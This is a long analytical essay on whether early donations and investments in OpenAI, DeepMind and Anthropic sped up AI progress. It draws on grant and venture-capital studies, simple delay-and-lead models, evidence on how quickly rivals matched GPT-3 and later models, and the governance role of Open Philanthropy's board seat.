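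The grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Of every hundred winners, about ten would have raised venture capital anyway, nine did so because of the grant, and 81 never did. The grant also raised the share of firms that earned any revenue from 52 to 63 percent.

The grant brought in more outside money for the winners. If other funders had been ready to replace it, the losers would have done about as well. Similarly, OpenAI's critics feared that a modest early sum would pay for a result that would attract a much larger investor.

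Howell also tested why grants attracted investors. The officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, so winning a grant gave investors little reason to think better of a firm. She concluded that firms used the money to build and test something they could show investors. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the testing had helped. Santoleri and co-authors came to a similar conclusion about a European grant scheme, where firms that received an official mark of quality but no money did no better afterwards.

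Winners of the first grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that the second grant roughly doubled a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but had no detectable effect on employment, wages or revenue. Too few firms applied for the cut-off design to work, so she compared winners with losers directly. That should have made the grant look more effective than it was, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Just over half of the firms that had found venture capital after the first grant did not apply for the second.

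Open Philanthropy's first instalment, which came before OpenAI's Dota victory, looks more like the first grant, while its 2018 and 2019 instalments look more like the second.

The first grant had the largest effect on the youngest firms. Its effect was also larger for solar and wind firms than for coal and gas firms, and larger when venture capital was scarce. This fits the expectation that DeepMind needed its early funders more than Anthropic did.

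The finding about venture capital is safer to rely on than the one about survival, for which the evidence is less consistent. Howell found no robust effect on survival in 2014, and the summary of the published article, *Financing Innovation* (2017), mentions venture capital, patents and revenue but not survival. Her later overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, lists survival among the outcomes the grant improved.

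### Other funders with other aims

The NBER overview also covers a study of American university researchers who lost federal money. Howell and four colleagues linked grant records from 22 universities to data on careers, patents and publications. Private funders replaced some of the lost money, but researchers whose funding was cut were about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up and twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent. They also published less, especially basic research. Unlike the federal government, companies usually claim rights over research they fund.

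This counts against Moskovitz's claim that OpenAI could have raised other money on equally good terms, though commercial terms might have sped OpenAI up.

The effect of early money may also depend on how freely the recipient can choose its project. The US Air Force ran two kinds of grant competition side by side, one with narrowly specified topics and one in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of getting venture capital and patents, but winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. The comparison with OpenAI is loose, because the Air Force was choosing projects and Open Philanthropy was funding a whole organisation. Still, it suggests that general support was more likely to speed up OpenAI than the safety grant OpenAI had first asked about.

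Other findings in the overview support the defenders of early funders. Among larger firms that won many government grants, public money displaced private investment. Several US states gave angel investors tax credits, which raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not detectably increase the number of new high-tech firms or jobs. Some investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. Professional investors mostly ignored it, because a small saving mattered little when they were hoping for a rare, enormous success. The same reasoning supports Tallinn's view that venture firms would have paid a somewhat higher price for Anthropic, since an investor hoping for a hundredfold return has little reason to refuse a deal because the price is 20 percent higher.

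### Good and bad years for raising money

Whether another investor steps in also depends on how much money investors have that year. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups first funded in busy quarters, when many others were too, with those first funded in quiet ones.

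Start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter had a 35 percent chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20 percent for those funded in a fairly quiet one. But among the start-ups that later sold shares to the public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day of the sale. They also had more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often. Investors in busy times seem to have backed more unusual companies, rather than simply lowering their standards because they had plenty of money.

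Promising technology may appear in waves and draw money after it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this explanation using buyout funds, which buy established companies with largely borrowed money. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good year for buyout funds tends to bring venture firms more money too, regardless of what new ideas are around. They used the money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to isolate this part of the variation in venture funding, and found that it had an even larger effect on risk-taking than the variation as a whole. This is persuasive unless general optimism brings buyout funds more money and then, more than a year later, also makes investors bolder about start-ups.

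In a related theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explained why a shortage of funding hurts unusual companies most. An investor in a company that will need several more rounds has to guess whether anyone will pay for them. If he expects money to be scarce, he chooses a safer company, even if he likes the idea. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need an active funding market to get through their first years.

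DeepMind needed repeated funding for a technology most investors had written off, so even a lead investor who believed in it had to wonder who would fund the next round. That worry would have made it one of the first companies to lose funding when investors grew cautious. A funder who cares about the research for its own sake, or fears what others might do with it, can partly ignore the worry, so such funders are hardest to replace in quiet years. In busy years they may be displacing investors who would have paid anyway, and founders can also expect better terms. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews research on how booms affect which kinds of firms get money and on what terms.

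Investors also miss good companies in any market. A partner at the venture firm Bessemer declined to meet Google's founders, who were renting his friend's garage. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999. Bessemer's refusal did Google little harm, but a historian with only Bessemer's records might have concluded that nobody wanted to fund Google.

### A fixed number of researchers

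More money may not lead to more research, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A lab spends much of its money on people, and only so many people can do the work. If every lab gets more money and the number of researchers stays the same, the labs bid against one another and the same researchers earn more.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found in survey data that scientists' pay rose significantly when the American government spent more on research. According to the article *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, pay rose for aeronautical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence, but not for civil or mining engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count higher pay as more research.

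The size of this effect depends on how many more researchers appear when pay rises. Let *e* be the percentage by which their number grows when pay rises by 1 percent. If other employers keep their salary budgets unchanged, the share of an extra dollar of salaries that buys additional research is roughly

*e* / (1 + *e*).

If the number of researchers is fixed, *e* is zero and the extra dollar buys no additional research. If *e* is 0.5, a third of the dollar buys additional research. Suppose *e* was 0.5 and OpenAI had spent half of a $10 million instalment on salaries and half on computing. The field would have gained about $1.7 million worth of researchers' work and $5 million of computing, which together equal two thirds of the instalment.

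For example, OpenAI gave its founding team raises at its launch, so it paid 57 percent more for the same people. The raises may have kept some of them from going to DeepMind, which would have helped OpenAI, but they didn't add any researchers to the field that week.

Over several years, high pay does increase the number of AI researchers, because physicists retrain and students choose AI over other subjects. The early labs may have sped this up by showing that AI paid well. Computing also took a growing share of the labs' budgets, and in 2017 OpenAI was too small a customer to raise the price of chips. Goolsbee's finding is therefore most relevant to the first few years of DeepMind and OpenAI, and to what they could achieve quickly.

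Pay can rise even when workers aren't scarce. In Howell's study, a first grant raised employment at the winning firms by about 19 percent, payroll by 29 percent and average wages by 11 percent. She and J. David Brown found that the extra pay went especially to the longest-serving employees, who had apparently accepted low pay while the firm was short of money, in return for more later.

### From small start-ups to AI labs

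The companies in the two cut-off studies were borderline cases, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the best-known researchers in their field, which should have made it easier for them to replace an early funder. The angel data offer some support for this. Kerr and colleagues found that companies that interested more angels were more likely to get venture financing, even among those the group didn't fund. Each additional interested angel went with an increase of about 0.6 percentage points, so a company that interested thirty angels was about 18 points more likely to find money elsewhere than one that interested none. DeepMind is a less clear case, because Hassabis was admired in games and neuroscience but investors had little regard for his kind of AI.

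The sums are harder to compare. The $150,000 awards in Howell's study would each have covered less than two days of OpenAI's spending in 2017, and the angel groups usually looked for deals of at most a few million dollars. That is enough for an energy firm to build a prototype, but not for a lab that needs hundreds of millions of dollars for chips. It may be better to compare the share of each recipient's budget that the money covers. Open Philanthropy's first instalment paid for about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, and a share that large could matter a good deal to an organisation of any size. Neither study can show whether a third is enough when the next step costs a billion dollars.

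The economists also measured different outcomes: they counted survivors, patents and funding rounds, whereas the argument about AI labs is largely about timing. A start-up that fails without a grant and one that takes three years longer to raise venture capital can both be recorded as having raised none when the study ends. The studies are therefore better evidence that early money can change a company's prospects than of how many months it saves.

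These studies also compare one company with another, so they can't measure whether early money changes how soon a whole field advances. Howell found no sign that winners harmed losers within the programme, but she wrote that her results don't show the programme's effect on energy venture funding overall.

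## Whether a slower lab would have meant slower AI

An early gift that speeds up a lab by some months may speed up the field by less, because a rival may be close behind. The difference depends on the lead, which is the time between when the first lab reaches a result and when the next lab would have reached it.

### Delay and lead

When the two top labs work independently, slowing the leader delays the field by the length of the slowdown or by the leader's lead over the runner-up, whichever is shorter. For example, if the leader is slowed by six months and the runner-up is four months behind, the runner-up reaches a given capability first and the field is delayed by four months. If the runner-up is nine months behind, the leader is still first and the field is delayed by the full six months.

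Labs rarely work independently, however. The runner-up may have read the leader's papers, or its managers may have found the money only because the leader embarrassed them. Say the runner-up in the first case would have taken two months longer without the leader's example. It would then have arrived six months after the leader's original date, and the field would have lost six months instead of four. If *D* is the leader's delay, *L* its lead, and *k* the number of months by which the runner-up slips, the field loses

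min(*D*, *L* + *k*),

meaning the smaller of the two quantities. The slip can also be negative. A runner-up that hires the researchers a poorer leader can't afford might arrive a month early, and the field would then lose only three months.

A lab in third place can fall a year behind without delaying the field, unless the labs ahead of it were working faster because of it or learning from it.

Nobody knows a lead in advance, and putting the average lead into the formula can exaggerate the field's loss. If a lab is delayed by six months and its lead is equally likely to be two months or twelve, the field would lose two months in the first case and six in the second, or four on average. Using the average lead of seven months would give a loss of six.

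### How long others took to match GPT-3

The best-studied lead is OpenAI's with GPT-3, which it published in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread to other organisations up to late 2022 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies.

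DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta, Facebook's parent company, set out to copy GPT-3 and published an equally good model after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried to copy it but failed.

The seven-month gap understates OpenAI's lead because it runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about fourteen months before DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020. Cottier estimates that OpenAI then held back its paper for about four months and DeepMind for about nine.

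DeepMind might have taken longer without OpenAI's example. OpenAI had published GPT-3 and the "scaling laws" behind it, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing and parameters. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had kept both to itself, someone else would have discovered the laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 within about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Counted from GPT-3's publication, that is about 13 months after OpenAI finished training it, with a range of 8 to 25 months. A lab that had discovered only the laws would still have had to train the model, so OpenAI's lead in models was probably longer than this.

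A delay of up to about a year at OpenAI would therefore have set the field back by most or all of that time. This helps the critics of the early funders. Defenders can't rely on OpenAI having had a close rival in 2020, so they have to show that OpenAI itself would have lost little time without a given donor. They have a reasonable case for Open Philanthropy's grant, since the extra money in 2017 probably went mostly to work on Dota and robots.

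Cottier also looked at what the followers had lacked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and computing power, but they hadn't seen how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Other organisations were short mainly of computing power, and then of people who knew how to train models that large.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | Meta's copy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
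| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These estimates are rough, and the $49 million could be anything from $15 million to $130 million. Still, $49 million is more than a third of the donations OpenAI said it had received as a nonprofit, so OpenAI would have struggled to train GPT-3 without Microsoft's $1 billion. Two years later Meta paid about an eighth as much, because chips had improved and others had published useful methods and software. A lab that can't afford a model this year may be able to afford it soon, so a shortage of money may not hold it back for long.

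Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped others catch up, ahead of donated computing and free software. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. But Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there began enlarging language models soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 then gave the project a push within the organisation. Irving had brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for large language models, so DeepMind's early start was partly due to OpenAI as well.

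By spring 2022, companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel had trained models in GPT-3's class. Google's PaLM was probably the world's most capable language model for a time, but Google didn't turn it into a public product. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google already had a model good enough to run a chatbot.

### How close the labs are now

OpenAI got further ahead again with GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Another 17 models held first place between then and June 2026, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

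The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took these figures as a sign that competition had become much stronger. But the figures measure how long each model led, and a lab often replaces its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. The delay-and-lead rule requires the time until a different lab reached the same score, which we can work out from Epoch's scores and release dates.

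| First to reach the score | Next lab to reach it | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 352 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 103 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 56 days |
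| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 84 days |

The leads from August 2025 on ranged from about three weeks to about three and a half months. If OpenAI had lost a year in 2025, the field would have reached GPT-5's level perhaps three months later, provided Google had kept to its schedule.

The scores are too imprecise to measure a lead to the day. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. In the data behind Epoch's study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points, and the margin of error for each model spans more than ten points. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year, so an error of one point moves a date by more than three weeks. Epoch also uses release dates, but a lab may have had its model for months before releasing it.

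If every worried funder had stayed away, the runner-up would have had to come from outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it matters how far behind their competitors are. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, just under four months after OpenAI first reached a similar score. The Chinese company Alibaba was six months behind Google with Qwen3.7-Max. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

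Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how fast others follow. Epoch AI found that the best of them had been four months behind the best closed models, on average, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the gap at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports wider gaps on some specialised tests, with a lag of six to seven months for finding and exploiting software weaknesses and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

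All these followers could learn from the leaders by reading their papers, and some train their own models on text written by a leader's model, which is known as distillation. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Meta and Alibaba would have had no GPT-3 to imitate and might be years behind where they are now. The lag of four to seven months is therefore useful for estimating how soon others would catch up if the three labs stopped today, but little help in estimating how advanced AI would be if those labs had never existed.

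### Turning money into months

To use the delay-and-lead rule we also need the size of the delay. Suppose a lab reaches a result when its resources, such as its training compute, pass a certain level, and those resources double every *d* months. A funder who raises them by a share *s* multiplies them by 1 + *s*. Without that funder the lab would have had to wait until ordinary growth had multiplied its resources by the same amount. The wait, and so the time that the money saves, is

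*d* × log₂(1 + *s*) months,

where log₂ gives the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by 1 + *s*. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months. A funder who adds 20 percent saves about a quarter of a doubling, or 1.4 months.

| Extra resources | Months saved if resources double every 5.2 months | Months saved if they double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
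| 20% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 12.0 |

The same percentage saves less time when resources are growing fast, because the lab would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

Open Philanthropy's first instalment to OpenAI paid for about a third of the lab's spending in 2017. If nobody would have replaced that money, it raised OpenAI's resources by half. OpenAI's spending was doubling about every eight months, so that increase saved it about five months. If other donors would have supplied half of the missing sum, the instalment saved about two months.

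Both answers assume that the money kept OpenAI's resources at the higher level until it reached the result in question, which a single payment doesn't do. By 2019, another $10 million was 1 percent of what Microsoft was about to invest, and when resources double every 5.2 months, a 1 percent increase saves two days. Early money has a lasting effect only if it leads to something that keeps growing, such as a larger investment or a group of researchers who would otherwise have left.

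The formula also assumes that only resources matter. If a lab needs a new idea, more chips may not bring the result sooner, although they may let its researchers test more ideas. And the formula takes the growth rate as given, but a funder who helps a lab succeed early could make everyone's spending grow faster.

The estimate also depends on whose resources are counted. Suppose all the labs doing similar work in 2017 spent $500 million between them, a figure invented for the example, and their spending also doubled every eight months. Open Philanthropy's $10 million would have added 2 percent to the total and brought the field's results forward by about a week. That estimate is right if OpenAI was doing much the same work as everyone else, but the five-month estimate is closer to the truth if OpenAI was pursuing a result that nobody else was.

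### The bet on scale

OpenAI does seem to have been doing something unusual with large language models. According to the journalist Karen Hao, quoted by the blogger henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up in smaller steps. At leading universities in those years, ten chips was a lot for a doctoral student to have.

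henryaj argues that the scaling laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and that nobody would have had the appetite for it otherwise. Several of the people who worked on them later founded Anthropic. The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway.

Hao doubts that another company would have scaled AI as quickly if OpenAI hadn't. She concluded that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor, including Google and DeepMind, put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what it would build and what it would be good for. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but by Hao's account the company's leaders didn't take up the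 idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

One critic guessed in 2025 that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Another, in an earlier forum discussion, made a rough guess of three to seven years. Someone else in that discussion thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots.

Guesses of three years or more are hard to reconcile with what DeepMind and Google did. DeepMind was enlarging its language models before GPT-3 came out and had Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. Adding 18 months, the top of Cottier's range for OpenAI's influence on DeepMind, brings OpenAI's lead to 32 months. Google trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed, so at least some of its managers were already willing to pay for very large models. The critics could reply that OpenAI's influence began before GPT-3, through GPT-2 and people like Irving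 who changed jobs, and they may be right. But a lead of one to two and a half years fits the record better than a lead of seven years.

A product also needs more than a large model. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI used a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. DeepMind or Google might have needed extra months to work out how to turn a language model into something the public wanted to use, although researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method together in 2017.

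How much an early GPT-3 speeds up later, more powerful AI depends on what limits progress. The participant who guessed three to seven years described two extremes. In one, only the price of computing matters, so a lab that spends heavily gets GPT-3 early, but far more capable AI still arrives on the same date, when chips become cheap enough. In the other, progress is a series of ideas that people have to find and test one after another, so finding one a year early brings every later one forward too. He thought the real world was closer to the second.

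The evidence mostly supports the view that a slower OpenAI would have meant slower AI in 2020, because Google had the computing power but not the idea that bigger training runs would pay off. The case is weaker now that every large lab knows this, and the fifth lab to try a bigger run teaches the others little. OpenAI's early donors therefore had more opportunity to change when AI advances arrived than anyone who funds the same share of a lab's budget today.

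However, this argument is about OpenAI as a whole. If none of its early donors had given money, labs might not have bet on scale until DeepMind did. But Amodei and Sutskever would probably still have been at OpenAI in 2019, with access to Microsoft's chips, if only one donor had stayed away.

Hao adds that the language models helped OpenAI get those chips. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, and by her account it persuaded him just enough for Microsoft's investment to go ahead. Without GPT-2, OpenAI might have received the billion dollars later or not at all.

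### ChatGPT and its rivals' spending

ChatGPT affected other companies' spending on AI far more than GPT-3 had. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab. Mark Zuckerberg regretted staying out and committed Meta's full resources to catching up. Chinese companies and investors began funding very large models once they saw how to earn the money back.

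One reply is that investors would have followed any lab's success. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, and Google had PaLM. If OpenAI had waited, one of them would probably have released a chatbot before long and set off the same rush of investment. But Google had reasons to hold back, since a chatbot that made embarrassing mistakes could have hurt its search business, and Anthropic was deliberately waiting. The rush could have been delayed for as long as both companies held back.

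The reply is also weaker if we imagine that OpenAI never existed. Anthropic's founders learned to build such models there, so Claude would not have existed either. The reply is strongest if we imagine OpenAI a few months slower.

A sudden rush of spending can have less effect than it seems to. By the formula above, if ChatGPT doubled the computing that rivals used and growth then continued at fivefold a year, the doubling saved them 5.2 months. A lasting change in the growth rate matters more. For example, labs would reach a result that needs a hundred times their current computing in 34 months at fivefold annual growth, but in 50 months at threefold growth, 16 months later.

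That difference depends on growth staying slower for all four years. If another lab's chatbot had set off the same rush a year later, growth would have been slower only for that year. The labs would have ended that year with three fifths of the computing they would otherwise have had, which at fivefold growth a year would have put them just under four months behind. Much of the disagreement about ChatGPT is therefore about how long it would have taken for another comparable success to come along. I know of no better estimate of that delay than the guesses on the forums.

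### Anthropic as a competitor

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026, first working on training Claude to operate computers and later leading a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He believes the company "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, helping China through distillation, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself.

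He also says that Anthropic's leaders were at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic published a version of the second position in 2023, saying it did not wish to advance the rate of progress.

Zarkesh knew the company from the inside, and after leaving he had hundreds of conversations with people outside it, including employees of other labs. But the letter gives no estimate of how many months Anthropic shortened anyone's schedule by, and the public evidence supports some of the three parts of his claim better than others.

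On Epoch's index, Anthropic has seldom led. It led for a time in early 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, and for 84 days that summer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It didn't lead again until Claude Fable 5, and it may not have led then. While OpenAI was ahead, a slower Anthropic would not have changed when the field first reached a given level of capability, unless OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

The index measures general ability in released models, so it can miss a lead in one kind of work or in an unreleased model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and shared the model with selected partners so that they could repair such flaws. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is decent evidence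 that Anthropic advanced the frontier in this field, though other labs' models may have found some of the flaws.

Pressure on rivals is harder to observe. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026, which suggests that they watch each other's release dates but doesn't show that either lab did its research faster. Epoch's scores do show that OpenAI would have held its lead for longer without Anthropic. Google took 70 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with Anthropic's 56, and seems to have had nothing to match GPT-5.4 Pro by the middle of June, more than three months after its release. With a longer lead, OpenAI might have spent more time on testing. But OpenAI and Google were already racing after ChatGPT, and OpenAI's managers had investors to satisfy whether or not Anthropic existed.

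If Chinese labs do learn by copying Claude's answers, that brings them closer to the front, but it can't by itself produce a result nobody has reached before, since they need a stronger model to copy. It still affects the field's pace indirectly. When the American labs' lead is shorter, the world gains less time if one of them slows down, and they have a better excuse not to. Without Claude, Chinese labs would have had one fewer good model to copy, but they could still have used OpenAI's or Google's.

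Of Zarkesh's claims about speed, the one about competitive pressure is the most plausible and the hardest to check. It also bears most directly on the funders, because Moskovitz and Tallinn helped start Anthropic, and a competitor can speed up other labs even if it is never first. With other investors, though, Anthropic might have competed more aggressively.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with some sacrifices. It has taken in outside evaluators, moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and delayed its next large training run. Under the delay-and-lead rule, such a delay can achieve little on its own. If Anthropic leads by seven weeks and waits three months, the field is delayed by seven weeks, and if OpenAI leads, the field may not be delayed at all. The field is delayed by the full length of Anthropic's wait only if the other labs wait too, or if they had been keeping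 pace with Anthropic and now feel able to slow down.

For this reason he worries more about cooperation than about speed. He thinks that Anthropic's leaders justify pushing ahead by saying they can't trust their competitors or China, and that this gives them a motive to keep distrusting both, because good relations would weaken the case for their work. He believes this has already hampered agreements between labs and between countries. He names no agreement that failed because of it, so it is hard to judge how much time has been lost.

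OpenAI recently decided to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs normally guard closely. He hopes labs could use a figure like this to agree on a shared pace, though he warns that it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each slowed down by six months under such an agreement, the next lab behind them would be one that hadn't signed. On Epoch's figures, that lab trails them by about four months if it is Meta and about six or seven if it is Chinese, so the agreement would delay the field by four to six months.

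## Staff, endorsement and board seats that came with the money

Early funders also gave labs advice, contacts and a good reputation among people who worried about AI. In the case of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, these may have mattered more than the $30 million. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he could argue for caution. But because of the grant, talented people who feared advanced AI may also have come to see OpenAI as a good place to work, and they could have sped up its progress.

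### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of a partnership. It wanted to be close to organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly). It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

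Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to lead to more safety research at OpenAI and elsewhere. It thought a leading lab's interest would make the subject more respectable and give researchers who cared about it better careers. Open Philanthropy's staff would learn about the field, get to know its best researchers and be better placed to spread their ideas. They also hoped to influence policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close.

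The account mentions some reservations but doesn't list risks. OpenAI had stressed at its launch that AI should be distributed widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought labs might have to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement, though it wouldn't have been surprised by new ones. It said it was willing to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of his housemate Dario, and that Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, also advised Open Philanthropy.

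Open Philanthropy's plan gave it a reason to want OpenAI to succeed. It hoped to influence an organisation with far more sway than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so a board seat at a lab that fell behind would have been of little use. Open Philanthropy also counted better careers in safety research as a benefit of the plan. Critics later worried that such careers drew talented people into a lab that was advancing quickly.

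Open Philanthropy made the grant before it did much of its best-known research on how soon powerful AI might arrive. Joe Carlsmith, who joined its staff in early 2019, recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that it was then starting a team to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities. He summarized those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The order of events may partly explain why the 2017 account didn't address whether the grant would make AI arrive sooner.

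### Karnofsky on the board

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He expected to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and for close study of future policy problems. He also wanted OpenAI to focus on high-quality basic research. That focus could have either slowed AI or sped it up, because the lab might release fewer products but make more of the discoveries that bring powerful AI closer.

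Little is known about what he achieved. Moskovitz said he wasn't sure what could be shared publicly, for legal reasons. Another participant in the forum discussion recalled Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This is second-hand, and both Moskovitz and Cotra belonged to the organisation that made the grant. Open Philanthropy had planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years to assess whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Neither Moskovitz nor Karnofsky cited any such review when defending the grant.

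Moskovitz hoped that "participating" had slowed AI down, and he may have meant the board seat as well as the cash. A director might slow a lab by opposing a fundraising plan, or by persuading it to publish less. Karnofsky reportedly disliked the plan for a for-profit arm, but OpenAI created one. Keeping results private could have mattered more, since Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months. Yet OpenAI had published GPT-3 and the scaling laws by the middle of 2020, shortly after the three-year grant ended. If Karnofsky argued for secrecy, he had limited success. He may have won smaller delays that outsiders can't see, but Moskovitz offered no example of one.

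Karnofsky discussed the grant in January 2023 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of AI than whichever company would otherwise have done similar work. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He said the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His ranking of it against Open Philanthropy's other grants is garbled in the published transcript, but he rejected the suggestion that it had done more harm than good.

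Karnofsky didn't estimate how much the grant had sped up OpenAI, or name a decision he had changed. He also had a personal stake in how people judged the labs. Daniela Amodei had co-founded Anthropic by then, and he now works there, as he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

Earlier in the podcast, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to try, of which nine might fail embarrassingly if the tenth was a big enough success. This approach works well when a failed grant loses only money. But a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can cause harm, which the one success would also have to make up for. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was somewhat conservative about possible harm and tried hard to understand the downsides of large grants before making them.

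The seat may have had a longer influence through Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who later joined OpenAI's board. Some have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her as his successor. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive. One participant in a continuing forum debate about the 2017 grant worried that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful lab or return and push out the safety-minded directors. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in a crisis, but the directors could not enforce their most important decision once OpenAI's staff and investors opposed it.

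### The grant as an endorsement

Soon after the grant, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI had gained Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a lab that cared about safety. The $30 million was only 3 percent of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have, so Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement. Others took the same figure to mean that Open Philanthropy had got the board seat cheaply.

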